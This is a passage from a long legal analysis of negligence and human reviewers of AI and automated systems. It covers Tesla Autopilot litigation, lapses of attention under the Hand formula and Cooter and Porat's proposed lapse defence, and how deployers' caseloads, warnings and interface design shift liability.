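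The field studies partly support Cummings. They show that drivers in general look away for longer when a system is steering, but they can't show that McGee would have left the phone on the floor if he had been steering himself. His 23 strikeouts could mean that Autopilot had made him complacent or that he was careless in any car.

Tesla's other main argument is that the car was as good as any on the road. The plaintiffs said it lacked three safeguards: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these was customary in 2019, and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. Under Florida law, juries must consider the state of the art at the time the product was made.

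Following industry custom protects a defendant less than this suggests, as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* found. General Motors had also been selling Super Cruise since 2017, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so two of the three safeguards were already available. Tesla has a stronger defense on the third. The Chamber points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. Posner counted the same kind of drawback against the Navy's metal cage. A longer lockout after a strikeout doesn't have this drawback, since it would mainly have inconvenienced drivers who kept ignoring warnings.

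The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argues that Florida reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that the jury held Tesla strictly liable without finding it at fault. The group relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. If the court doesn't throw out the punitive award, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it limited to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce it from $200 million to about $128 million.

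The plaintiffs answer that Tesla put Autopilot on the road before it was safe. They also cite Tesla's public statements, including one in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw that video, though he had probably watched others, including one of people driving a Tesla hands-free.

If the percentages are upheld, they will give courts a precedent for splitting the blame between a reviewer and a developer. They are less useful as a guide to the right split, because a jury doesn't have to explain its numbers. This jury might have assigned Tesla a third of the blame because of the weak monitoring, the system's name, or the car's failure to sound an alert when it detected a pedestrian.

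### The Texas manslaughter charge

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into the home of Martha Avila, 76, who died. The driver, Michael Butler, told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. He said he was making a delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

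According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car's data show that Butler had engaged the system but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Police found no alcohol or common street drugs in his body, and he denied having felt ill. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone held searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

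Prosecutors charged Butler with one count of manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, and he appeared before a judge the next day. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that the court set bond and that Avila's family has filed a lawsuit. No court has found Butler guilty. The NTSB is still working out the probable cause, so The Next Web's summary goes too far in saying that the board has blamed the driver and not the software.

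Manslaughter in Texas means recklessly causing a death, so the prosecution has to show that Butler was aware of the risk and disregarded it. If he floored the pedal to make the car go faster, that is easy to believe. If he lost consciousness with his foot on it, he may not even have been negligent, unless he had some warning that he might pass out.

California prosecutors had already charged another Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. According to NHPR, this appears to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated system. The driver pleaded no contest and received probation.

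### Override, distraction and lapse

The prosecution alleges that the dangerous act was Butler's own, not an error by the system. If that is true, he didn't fail as a reviewer, because a reviewer is negligent for letting the system's error through. A court can judge him as it would judge anyone who drove at 70 mph down a residential street. The quality of Tesla's driver monitoring hardly matters, unless a better monitor would have detected an unconscious driver and the car could have stopped.

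Vasquez is the clearest case of a negligent reviewer. She repeatedly looked away during a trip on which her whole job was to watch, and the only burden of watching was boredom. Uber's failures are a reason for Uber to pay as well, but they don't make it reasonable to look at a phone, whichever phone it was.

McGee looked away for only a few seconds, and the Hand formula can give different answers for a glance that short. Suppose that a system needs the driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and that each missed intervention does $200,000 of harm on average. At 60 mph, that is one intervention every 60,000 seconds, so a five-second reach for a phone has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of coinciding with one. The expected harm is about $17. Pulling over to pick up the phone would take two minutes, which costs 67 cents if the driver's time is worth $20 an hour. The expected harm of reaching for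 the phone while driving is about 25 times that cost, so doing it is negligent under the formula.

If the system needed the driver to intervene only once every 100,000 miles, the expected harm would fall to 17 cents. Reaching for the phone would then pass the Hand test, even though the owner's manual would still forbid it. Drivers who become less attentive as they get used to a good system may be making a rough version of this calculation. But they can't easily judge the failure rate from experience, because a month without trouble looks much the same whether the system fails once in 10,000 miles or once in 100,000.

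McGee can't use this defence. He was a few miles from home, on a road with a stop sign that he knew the car would not obey, so he would almost certainly have to take over. He had also turned the speed up himself. He is less blameworthy than someone who watched a television show, because he looked away only briefly, but he still chose to reach for the phone.

The 21 people who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but they still didn't brake in time.

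## Is a lapse of attention negligence?

A Maryland driver lost in court after making a mistake on a public road similar to the one drivers made on Volvo's test track. The law professor John Goldberg describes the case in a 2021 review of Nicolas Cornell's essay *Looking and Seeing* on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. The driver, Dashiell, was traveling at a lawful speed on a clear, dry day in the mid-twentieth century when he hit a large mule. He was tuning the radio, but he testified that his eyes were on the road and that he never saw the animal. Moore, a hitchhiker he had picked up, was seriously injured, sued him and won.

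Whoever decided the facts may have disbelieved Dashiell. But Cornell reads *Moore v. Dashiell* to mean that failing to see the mule was negligent in itself, even if Dashiell was watching the road as carefully as he should have been.

A lapse is an unintended drop in care by someone who was trying to be careful. Some errors are too faint for even an alert reviewer to find, so missing one is not always a lapse. Everyone lapses, though. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) quotes an American government study in which "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., those with no accident in the previous five years, made at least nine errors in every five minutes of driving. A reviewer who checks thousands of outputs is just as certain to lapse on some of them. If courts treat each lapse as a breach, nobody can be sure of avoiding negligence by being careful.

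Courts usually treat a lapse of attention as negligence. The person who lapsed may otherwise be as careful as anyone could be, or may have a long habit of carelessness. Fennell (2018), in *Accidents and Aggregates*, points out that courts don't distinguish between the two, because they judge only the moment that caused the accident. Radiologists face a similar problem. Smith and Coll (2005), in *Error of Perception or Perception of Error*, found more than 300 American malpractice cases about radiologists' errors of perception. In the vast majority, the radiologist had missed an abnormality that was evident in retrospect. The only evidence that missing it was a breach came from experts' opinions.

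### Precautions that nobody can store

In *The American Negligence Rule*, law professor Mark Grady (2019) traces the problem to the kind of precaution involved. Grady calls a fence or a fire escape a durable precaution because, once bought, it protects people for years. Checking the fence for holes is nondurable because each check protects people only for a while, and a year's checks can't all be done in advance. Grady compares durable precautions to capital and nondurable ones to labour.

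Grady also separates a plan from a slip in carrying it out. Surgeons count the sponges they put into a patient and count them again before closing. Never counting is a bad plan, and it is easy to show under the Hand formula that it is negligent. If a surgeon always counts but once fails to notice that the numbers differ, the plan is good and the surgeon has made what Grady calls a compliance error. It is much harder to say whether a reasonable surgeon would ever make that error.

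Better technology multiplies these errors. Grady first argued this in 1988, and De Mot and Depoorter (2010) formalized his theory in *Technology & Torts*. A dialysis machine lasts for years, but somebody has to connect each patient properly, test the machine and keep watching the treatment. Kidney failure used to kill people whatever anyone did, but now that the machine exists, a patient can die because a nurse forgot a check.

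An AI system creates occasions for lapses in the same way. A platform installs its software once, but a moderator must then pay attention to every post the software flags. Suppose a moderator judges 1,400 posts a day and pays proper attention to 99.9% of them. The moderator will still have an average of 1.4 lapses a day. If the software is wrong about one post in a hundred, a lapse will coincide with an error about once every 71 working days.

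De Mot and Depoorter's numerical example shows why a careful person might accept some lapses. A nurse has to check a machine 500 times a year. Each check costs $100, and forgetting one creates a 2% chance of $100,000 in harm. (The paper gives the harm as $10,000 at one point, but its totals use the larger figure.) The nurse remembers 99% of the checks with $5,000 of training and all of them with $25,000.

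Each forgotten check is negligent under the Hand formula, because spending $100 would have prevented an expected $2,000 of harm. But the longer training isn't worth buying, because it costs another $20,000, plus $500 for the five extra checks, and prevents only $10,000 of expected harm. A sensible nurse therefore takes the short course, forgets five checks a year, and is liable for negligence whenever a lapse hurts somebody. De Mot and Depoorter call such situations "pockets of strict liability" within negligence law, since the nurse pays even though more training wouldn't have been worthwhile.

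The fear of being sued can also cause lapses. A doctor who checks one machine every ten minutes to avoid a lawsuit will find it harder to remember to check another. A radiologist who re-examines every AI mark for the same reason may have less attention left for a tumour that the AI didn't mark.

### Juries that forgive

American courts excuse forgetting more often than this theory implies. Much of the evidence comes from Grady's later work. Judges have allowed juries to clear surgeons who left sponges in patients, pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug, and drivers who hit a stopped car from behind and offered no excuse. In *Minnegren v. Nozar* (2016), a California driver ran a stop sign and hit another car. He told the court that he was "only human" and had made a mistake. The jury found for him, and the appeals court upheld the verdict and made the injured woman pay his court costs.

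A case against a Georgia nightclub is closer to AI review. The club's security staff and uniformed officers searched every customer for weapons in two steps, but missed the weapon that one customer then used to attack the plaintiff. The court ruled for the club without sending the case to a jury. Grady reads the decision as suggesting that a defendant with an elaborate and costly safety plan shouldn't be liable for every lapse in it, because that would punish people for investing in safety. A deployer with a serious review process could make the same argument about one missed error.

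But a reviewer can't rely on a jury's forgiveness. Jurors don't give reasons, and they may excuse one pharmacist and hold the next liable for the same mistake because they sympathize more with the first. In *Huetter v. Andrews* (1949), a young man just discharged from the Marine Corps drove into an elderly woman's car after failing to notice it crossing the road ahead. He and his lawyer wore their discharge buttons at the trial, and the jury cleared him. The appeals court held that he had been negligent and that the jury might have been improperly sympathetic. A rule based on how well someone had guarded against lapses would be more predictable.

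### Care as a draw from a distribution

Cooter and Porat (2014) propose such a rule in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*. They start with a driver on the long, straight road from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The limit is 70 mph and the driver aims for 65, but nobody without cruise control can hold exactly 65 for hours. Near the end of the trip the car drifts up to 73, and the driver has an accident that wouldn't have happened at 70.

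The driver didn't choose to drive at 73. In Cooter and Porat's model, a person's care at any moment is a random draw from a range of possible levels, and a lapse is an unusually low draw. A first-order precaution is the careful act itself, here keeping to a safe speed. A second-order precaution is anything that makes lapses rarer or less harmful, such as sleeping well the night before, checking the speedometer often or aiming for a lower speed.

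They write x₁ for first-order care, which is partly random, and x₂ for second-order care, which the person controls. The law sets a standard, x₁*, for first-order care. Then

chance of a lapse = probability that x₁ < x₁*, given x₂

More second-order care can lower this probability by raising the average level of care or making care more consistent. Suppose the time a radiologist spends paying real attention to each scan follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the standard of care is 40 seconds.

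| Second-order precaution | Average attention | Standard deviation | Scans given under 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual routine | 60 sec | 10 sec | 23 in 1,000 |
| Aiming to look longer | 65 sec | 10 sec | 6 in 1,000 |
| Regular breaks | 60 sec | 8 sec | 6 in 1,000 |

The Hand formula can then set the standard for second-order care, x₂*. Regular breaks prevent about 17 lapses per 1,000 scans. If one scan in a hundred has an AI error that this radiologist would miss only because of a lapse, and each miss costs $20,000, the breaks prevent about $3,400 of harm per 1,000 scans. If the breaks cost less than that, the radiologist should take them. The other six lapses per 1,000 will still happen, and if preventing them would cost more than the harm they do, even a reasonable radiologist will have them.

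### Three liability rules

Cooter and Porat compare three rules for deciding who pays after a lapse.

| Rule | When the injurer pays | Effect on second-order care | Effect on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | First-order care fell short | Probably too much | No legal reason to keep them |
| Victim must prove both | Victim proves that both kinds fell short | Too little | No legal reason to keep them |
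| Lapse defence | First-order care fell short, unless the injurer proves reasonable second-order care | About right | Worth keeping if they are cheap enough |

Courts usually apply the first rule, which gives people a reason to prevent lapses to avoid lawsuits. But a reviewer whose care falls just below the standard may have to pay for all the harm, while one who just meets it pays nothing. Reviewers can therefore benefit from taking much more care than the standard requires, though the extra care protects them from liability more than it protects anyone else from harm.

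Consumers faced the second rule in the early twentieth century when they sued manufacturers over defective products. Someone hurt by a cracked bottle usually had to prove that the factory's quality control was poor, but seldom had the evidence. Manufacturers had no reason to create that evidence, and because they expected to escape liability under this rule, they had little reason to improve their quality control either.

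Under the third rule, the victim proves that the reviewer's care fell short, and the reviewer can escape liability by proving reasonable second-order care. Cooter and Porat want courts to adopt this defence more widely. They put the burden of proving that care on the injurer, who is better placed to know what precautions the injurer took.

The defence would encourage people to keep records by making the records valuable. Suppose a radiology practice takes every reasonable step against lapses, and the remaining ones do $50,000 of harm a year. Records of breaks, training and daily caseloads would cost $5,000 a year. They would save the practice $50,000 a year under the third rule but nothing under the first, where reasonable preparation is no excuse. A practice that had never given its radiologists breaks couldn't honestly record any, so it would have a reason to start giving them.

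However, a log of breaks doesn't show how well a reviewer concentrated between them, and Cooter and Porat count concentration as a second-order precaution. Some reviewers might learn to produce good records without being careful, much as Autopilot drivers learned to pass the car's attention check by nudging the wheel.

The defence also covers only lapses. In an example that Cooter and Porat credit to Mark Geistfeld, a car swerves into a parked car. The defence might apply if the driver's foot slipped on the pedal, but it wouldn't if the driver was reaching for a cassette on the floor. For the same reason, it wouldn't cover George McGee, who reached for his phone before the Key Largo crash, or a lawyer who decided not to look up a citation.

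### A human reviewer or an unreviewed machine

Liability for lapses may also lead organisations to replace people with machines that do more harm. In Cooter and Porat's example, an activity causes 500 of harm if nobody takes precautions. Precaution A costs 100 and reduces the harm to 300, for a total cost of 400. Precaution B costs 120 and reduces the harm to 350, for a total cost of 470, so A is better.

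The injurer may still choose B. Suppose human lapses cause all the harm that remains under A, and natural causes account for all the harm that remains under B. Without a lapse defence, the injurer pays 100 for precaution A and 300 in damages. Under B, the injurer pays 120 for the precaution and no damages, because nobody was negligent.

Now suppose A is a hospital's human reviewer, B is a machine whose output nobody reviews, and the figures are in thousands of dollars a year. The machine's errors take the place of natural causes. We assume a court would find no negligence in them because the hospital bought a good system and maintained it properly.

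| | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total cost | Hospital pays without the defence | Hospital pays with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 100 | 300 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Unreviewed machine | 120 | 350 | 470 | 120 | 120 |

With the defence, the hospital keeps the reviewer. Without it, the hospital saves $280,000 by removing the reviewer, while its patients suffer another $50,000 of harm. The hospital would then choose the machine at any price below $400,000.

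Fennell explains why courts might treat machine errors and human lapses differently. When a machine has a known error rate, people ask whether its overall record could be improved at a reasonable cost, and one error in a good record looks like bad luck. But they judge a person by the single moment that went wrong. She also notes that Grady expects new machines to create more work in which people can lapse, whereas Cooter and Porat worry that machines will replace people. A hospital could do both, first adding AI that its radiologists must check and later removing the check.

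A court could instead hold that the hospital was negligent to use the machine without a reviewer, since a reviewer would have cost less and prevented more harm. Cooter and Porat acknowledge this but say the court would need a lot of information about precautions the hospital didn't take. The patient would also have trouble proving causation. If a reviewer would have prevented $50,000 of the machine's $350,000 of harm, the chance that a reviewer would have prevented this patient's injury is only one in seven.

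The defence leads to the right choice here partly because the better precaution is also cheaper for the hospital. Suppose the machine improves until it leaves only $250,000 of harm. Its total cost falls to $370,000, which is $30,000 less than the reviewer's, so the hospital should replace the reviewer. But with the defence, the hospital still pays $100,000 for the reviewer and would pay $120,000 for the machine, so it keeps the reviewer and society loses $30,000 a year. A court could prevent this by refusing the defence to a hospital that should have switched, but it would again need to compare the total costs of the reviewer and the machine.

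Under strict liability, the hospital would make the right choice in both cases. It would pay for all the remaining harm, so it would compare $400,000 with $470,000 at first and keep the reviewer, then compare $400,000 with $370,000 and switch. Cooter and Porat mention this alternative but don't pursue it.

### Where courts already excuse lapses

Courts already apply something like the lapse defence in emergencies. A person who suddenly faces imminent danger, with no time to weigh the options, isn't negligent for choosing a response that later looks wrong. The rule doesn't protect anyone whose own negligence caused the emergency. The safety driver in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, had only a fraction of a second between the alert and the impact, but her failure to watch the road had helped create the danger. The drivers on the Volvo track would have had a better claim to this defence if they had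 hurt someone, because they were watching the road when the car ahead swerved.

Rules that require gross negligence also excuse most lapses. Some states passed "guest statutes", under which a passenger getting a lift could sue the driver only for gross negligence or worse. Courts often held that a momentary lapse wasn't enough, though an Illinois court once called taking one's eyes off the road wilful and wanton misconduct. In a manslaughter case that Cooter and Porat cite, a judge observed that most drivers have run a stop sign through a momentary lapse. The judge thought such a lapse could support a damages suit but not a manslaughter conviction. A reviewer's lapse could similarly make an employer liable for compensation without justifying punitive damages.

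Doctors get some protection for errors of judgment. Cooter and Porat write that if a doctor prepares properly before deciding to deliver a baby by Caesarean section, courts ordinarily don't examine whether the decision was reasonable. Courts are less forgiving when a doctor carries out the delivery badly. In *Powell v. Kleinman* (2007), a patient sued over a late diagnosis of a spinal cord injury. A California appeals court rejected the claim that his doctors should have tested for weakness earlier, which Cooter and Porat treat as a question of judgment. It allowed two other claims to proceed, one over an MRI scan the doctors had decided on but never carried out, and one over their unconfirmed assumption that hospital staff had checked the spinal cord. A reviewer who assumes that someone else has checked an AI system's output is in much the same position.

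Cooter and Porat estimated that about 80% of 191,082 American malpractice claims from 1991 to 2005 alleged bad execution and 20% bad judgment. That fits their account, but doctors may make more errors of execution, or patients may find those errors easier to prove.

This distinction is hard to apply to a missed tumour. Cooter and Porat list failing to diagnose as a lapse in decision and misreading a test as a lapse in execution, and a radiologist who misses a tumour may have done both. The lapse was in decision if the radiologist looked at the spot and thought it harmless, and in execution if the radiologist never noticed it, but the radiologist's report might be the same in both cases.

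Courts have also become warier of excusing errors of judgment. Several states have rejected a jury instruction that doctors aren't liable for a mere error of judgment (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004). In *Riggins v. Mauriello* (1992), Delaware's supreme court said that such an instruction could too easily lead jurors to excuse a negligent doctor. Caldwell and Seamone (2007), in *Excusable Neglect in Malpractice Suits against Radiologists*, proposed a narrower instruction, telling jurors that radiologists make particular kinds of error without being negligent.

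### A moment's carelessness and a huge loss

The argument for excusing lapses is also about fairness. *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (Waldron, 1995) describes two hypothetical drivers, Fate and Fortune, passing through a shopping district. Each turns for a moment to look at a shoe sale. Nothing happens to Fortune. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. Only Fate owes anything, although he was no more careless than Fortune.

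How we judge people depends on things outside their control, which philosophers call moral luck. AI review involves a great deal of it. Suppose two radiologists each let their attention drift during one scan, and only one of the scans shows a tumour that the AI missed. If the AI is wrong about one scan in a hundred, 99 out of 100 such lapses do no harm, and probably nobody learns of them. Keating says in *Negligent Wrongs* that everyone takes their eyes off the road at some time and that the moral blame for doing so is slight, though the damages can still be enormous.

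The lapse defence would correct only part of this unfairness. Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, distinguish luck in whether a person meets the legal standard from luck in whether failing to meet it hurts anyone. Fate and Fortune differ only in the second kind. The defence addresses the first kind by protecting people who guarded against lapses but still fell short by chance. If two radiologists came to work exhausted after a party and only one missed a tumour, neither could use the defence, and only the one who missed the tumour would have to pay damages. Fate might not be able to use it either, because he chose to look at the shoes.

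Dashiell is a better test, because nobody identified anything he should have done differently beforehand. Some philosophers Cornell discusses think a person can't do wrong by accidentally failing to notice something, because they had no chance to decide otherwise. Others, whose view is close to Cooter and Porat's, would blame that person only if the failure resulted from an earlier wrong, such as driving after taking a medicine that causes drowsiness. A third group, including Goldberg, thinks negligence means failing to act with the required care on that occasion, whatever the reason.

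Cornell thinks that someone who injures another person owes them a justification, and that "I didn't see" isn't one. The lapse defence also puts the burden of explanation on the injurer. But Cooter and Porat would accept a further answer from a reviewer who had slept well, trained properly and taken breaks. Goldberg objects that modern law instead requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was careless.

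Moral luck also matters less when a large organisation pays. Fate faced ruin because one person had to bear the whole loss. Keating would assign such losses to the activity that regularly produces them, so that a business pays for the accidents it causes even when nobody was at fault. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year can expect some lapses and insure against them, so it has a weaker complaint about bad luck than a person driving their own car.

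### Objections to the defence

If courts accept the lapse defence, the victim gets no damages. Hurt would still be in a wheelchair, with nothing from the reviewer to pay for his care, even if the reviewer had slept well. He was unlucky too, and he did nothing careless. Excusing the injurer puts the cost of bad luck on the person it has already harmed most, which is hard to defend as fair unless the victim has other insurance or a public scheme pays.

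The defence can also make harmful activities too cheap. Suppose a company makes $200,000 a year from an AI system, and its reviewers' lapses do $300,000 of harm a year to strangers even though it takes every reasonable second-order precaution. If it must pay for that harm, it loses $100,000 a year and will stop using the system or find a better one. With the defence, it keeps the $200,000 and has a reason to expand.

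Cooter and Porat accept this objection for activities whose effects on other people are mostly harmful, such as driving. They think the defence suits activities that benefit others more than they pay the person doing them, such as volunteering and medicine, because liability may discourage people from doing enough of them. On this view, a radiologist who checks AI readings has a good claim to the defence, and a driver whose car is steering itself has a poor one. Many deployers would be harder to classify. For example, a company that sells gun alerts to schools may protect thousands of students while exposing a few to armed police.

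Even when a reviewer prepared poorly, the victim may also have trouble proving that this caused the harm. Suppose coming to work tired raises the chance of a harmful lapse from 3% to 4%, and a lapse then hurts someone. There is a three in four chance that it would have happened anyway, so a court that requires the victim to show that tiredness probably caused the harm will find for the reviewer. If courts always reasoned this way, people would have little reason to rest. Courts could instead presume that the tiredness caused the harm, or award the victim a quarter of the loss. Cooter and Porat offer no general solution, but think even the presumption would improve on the present rule.

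They also leave open what should happen when a doctor lapses because the hospital demanded too many extra hours. They write that if courts let the doctor use the defence, it will be essential to hold the hospital liable for its own negligence.

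## When is the fault in the design of the review rather than in the reviewer?

A hospital can be negligent in how it sets up a review, whether or not the radiologist who missed a tumour was also careless. Each is judged separately because they control different precautions. The radiologist decides where to look and when to ask for help. The hospital decides how many scans the radiologist must read in a day, and the software's developer decides what appears on the screen.

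### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The operators' other readings suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

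Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected the readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

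Elish attributes the blame placed on pilots partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way to see the fault, which investigators traced to the manufacturer.

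Elish writes that the actions of the staff at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse, so she doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. She studies public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their news coverage, so we can't use it to estimate how often courts make the same mistake.

A reviewer can be both a scapegoat and careless. Htin attributes the Tempe safety driver's distraction to the vigilance decrement, which may explain why she was tempted to look away but doesn't make looking away reasonable. A court can ask whether a careful person in the same position, with the same screen and workload, would have caught the error. The reviewer was at fault if the answer is yes, and not otherwise. Even when the reviewer was at fault, the organisation may be too, because a reasonable employer guards against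 carelessness that is known to be common.

### What the reviewer is there to do

A reviewer can hardly be at fault for failing at a job that nobody gave them. These are the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
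| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect by having a human make the decision |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Link the system to its users |

Missing an error is a failure only in the first two roles. One person often fills several roles at once, and organisations seldom say which they want. A job description may say "check every output" while the working conditions suit only a stand-in, and the conditions are better evidence of what the organisation wanted.

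Crootof and colleagues warn against adding a person just because people are good at things that machines do badly, since the combination has weaknesses of its own. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain switched a new, error-prone navigation system to manual, unaware that this removed safeguards. The crew then lost track of which station was steering, because the notice that identified it was in tiny type, and the ship hit another vessel. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences. Under the Hand formula, the tiny type is a clear case of negligent design, because larger type would have cost almost nothing.

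Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, argues that rules requiring human oversight often legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing the algorithms. He would shift the emphasis from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud is a good test of his argument. An audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, but an agency that is wrong in 44% of its fraud findings shouldn't be making those accusations at all. The state later promised to involve a person in every decision, which doesn't settle whether the agency should be making them.

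### Why negligence law struggles with users of AI

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that AI will leave many injured people without compensation. A user is negligent only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. When a system finds patterns that people can't see, its user may be unable to tell a mistake from a discovery. If it was reasonable to use the system, it was also reasonable to miss an error the user couldn't detect. A court would then have to hold users liable for every such error or for none, and Selbst expects courts to prefer none.

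His other main argument is about attention. A court could require anyone who agrees to supervise a nearly self-driving car to stay extraordinarily alert, or it could accept that average people can't. The stricter standard would discourage people from using the technology, and the more lenient one would leave more victims uncompensated. Grady showed that negligence law has always punished some lapses that nobody could wholly avoid, but Selbst thinks AI could turn that exception into the usual case.

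He is persuasive about the user, but less persuasive about the victim's overall chances. The victim can also sue the organisation that chose the system and designed the review, and those choices don't depend on anyone spotting one error in real time.

Design can also affect which errors a careful reviewer finds. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma patients in the hospital's records had done better, probably because they noticed symptoms early and got emergency treatment. Doctors could see that the rule was medically absurd because the developers had built a model people could read. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, reading it would have helped much less, because doctors would not have known whether the link was real.

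### The deployer's and developer's precautions

The Hand formula works for these choices in the same way as for a minute of review.

Caseload is the easiest of them to quantify. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, the due time was 8.5 minutes, which allows about 56 outputs in an eight-hour day. The table shows what happens if the deployer assigns more.

| Outputs a day | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Added harm a day | Daily cost of enough extra reviewers |
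|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 8.5 | 69% | None | None |
| 100 | 4.8 | 64% | $1,070 | $370 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 49% | $8,000 | $1,220 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 32% | $29,900 | $2,920 |

At 100 outputs a day, the catch rate has fallen by only five percentage points, too little to notice without measuring, but the deployer is already negligent by a factor of almost three. The real figure could be worse, because the table leaves out fatigue. A platform that sets moderators' quotas could do the same calculation for each kind of post.

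The developer and the hospital can each take a precaution about the order in which the radiologist sees the scan and the AI's marks. Suppose a developer spends $200,000 building a setting that hides the marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, and hospitals use it on ten million scans, which works out to two cents a scan. In the earlier mammogram example, the AI missed one visible cancer per 1,000 women, and each miss cost $200,000. The setting is therefore worth building if it raises the chance of catching those cancers by at least a hundredth of a percentage point. Each hospital can then decide whether using it justifies the added reading time, which costs about $2 per woman, but only if the developer offers the setting.

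Warnings are easy to issue, but they use up the reviewer's attention. Selbst cites research on software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The software warned so often that doctors ignored it or switched it off, and it recorded that they had done so. Suppose a doctor gets 1,000 warnings over ten days, of which 20 matter, and heeds one in five. Four of the important warnings have an effect. If the developer cuts the total to 200, of which 18 matter, and the doctor now heeds 70%, about 13 do. But a patient harmed after the developer removed one of the other two important warnings would have an obvious complaint against the developer, whereas the harm from too many warnings looks like the doctor's fault. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages developers to warn too much, unless courts consider that each warning takes attention from the others.

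A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort reviews by how much the person can change. A route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a series of questions whose answers shape the route. They think people who can only accept or reject may be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the process. Greater involvement gives the person more insight into the system but makes it harder to tell afterwards who caused an error.

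Letting reviewers answer "I can't tell" needn't cost much. If they pass 2% of outputs to a second reader at $30 each, this adds an average of 60 cents per output. If the second reader catches another 5% of the errors, that prevents $10 of harm per output. But the option is worthless if a manager treats every use of it as a sign of weakness.

The deployer can find out whether any of this works by monitoring outputs. Suppose it spends $9,000 to audit 300 outputs for half an hour each. The sample will contain about three errors if the error rate is 1%, and usually none if it is 0.1%. In the earlier example, mistaking the higher rate for the lower one cost $13.40 per output, so an audit that corrects that mistake recovers its cost after about 670 outputs.

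### When the employer pays

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for its employees' negligence. Selbst describes it as a kind of strict liability for an employer that can't directly affect the level of care, but in AI review the employer often affects that level of care more than anyone else.

The rule makes the employer liable only if the employee was negligent. If a quota made a good review impossible, the reviewer wasn't negligent, so the employer isn't liable under the rule. Worse working conditions therefore weaken this claim, but they strengthen a claim that the employer was itself negligent in setting the quota, so the injured person should make both.

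Vicarious liability also usually covers only employees, and platforms hire many of their moderators through contractors. A company isn't normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it remains liable for its own, such as giving the contractor an impossible target.

The reviewer's protection is also incomplete. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his father, a fellow employee. Employers seldom do this, but no rule about who pays damages protects a reviewer from dismissal, professional discipline or prosecution.

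### A model of how to share liability

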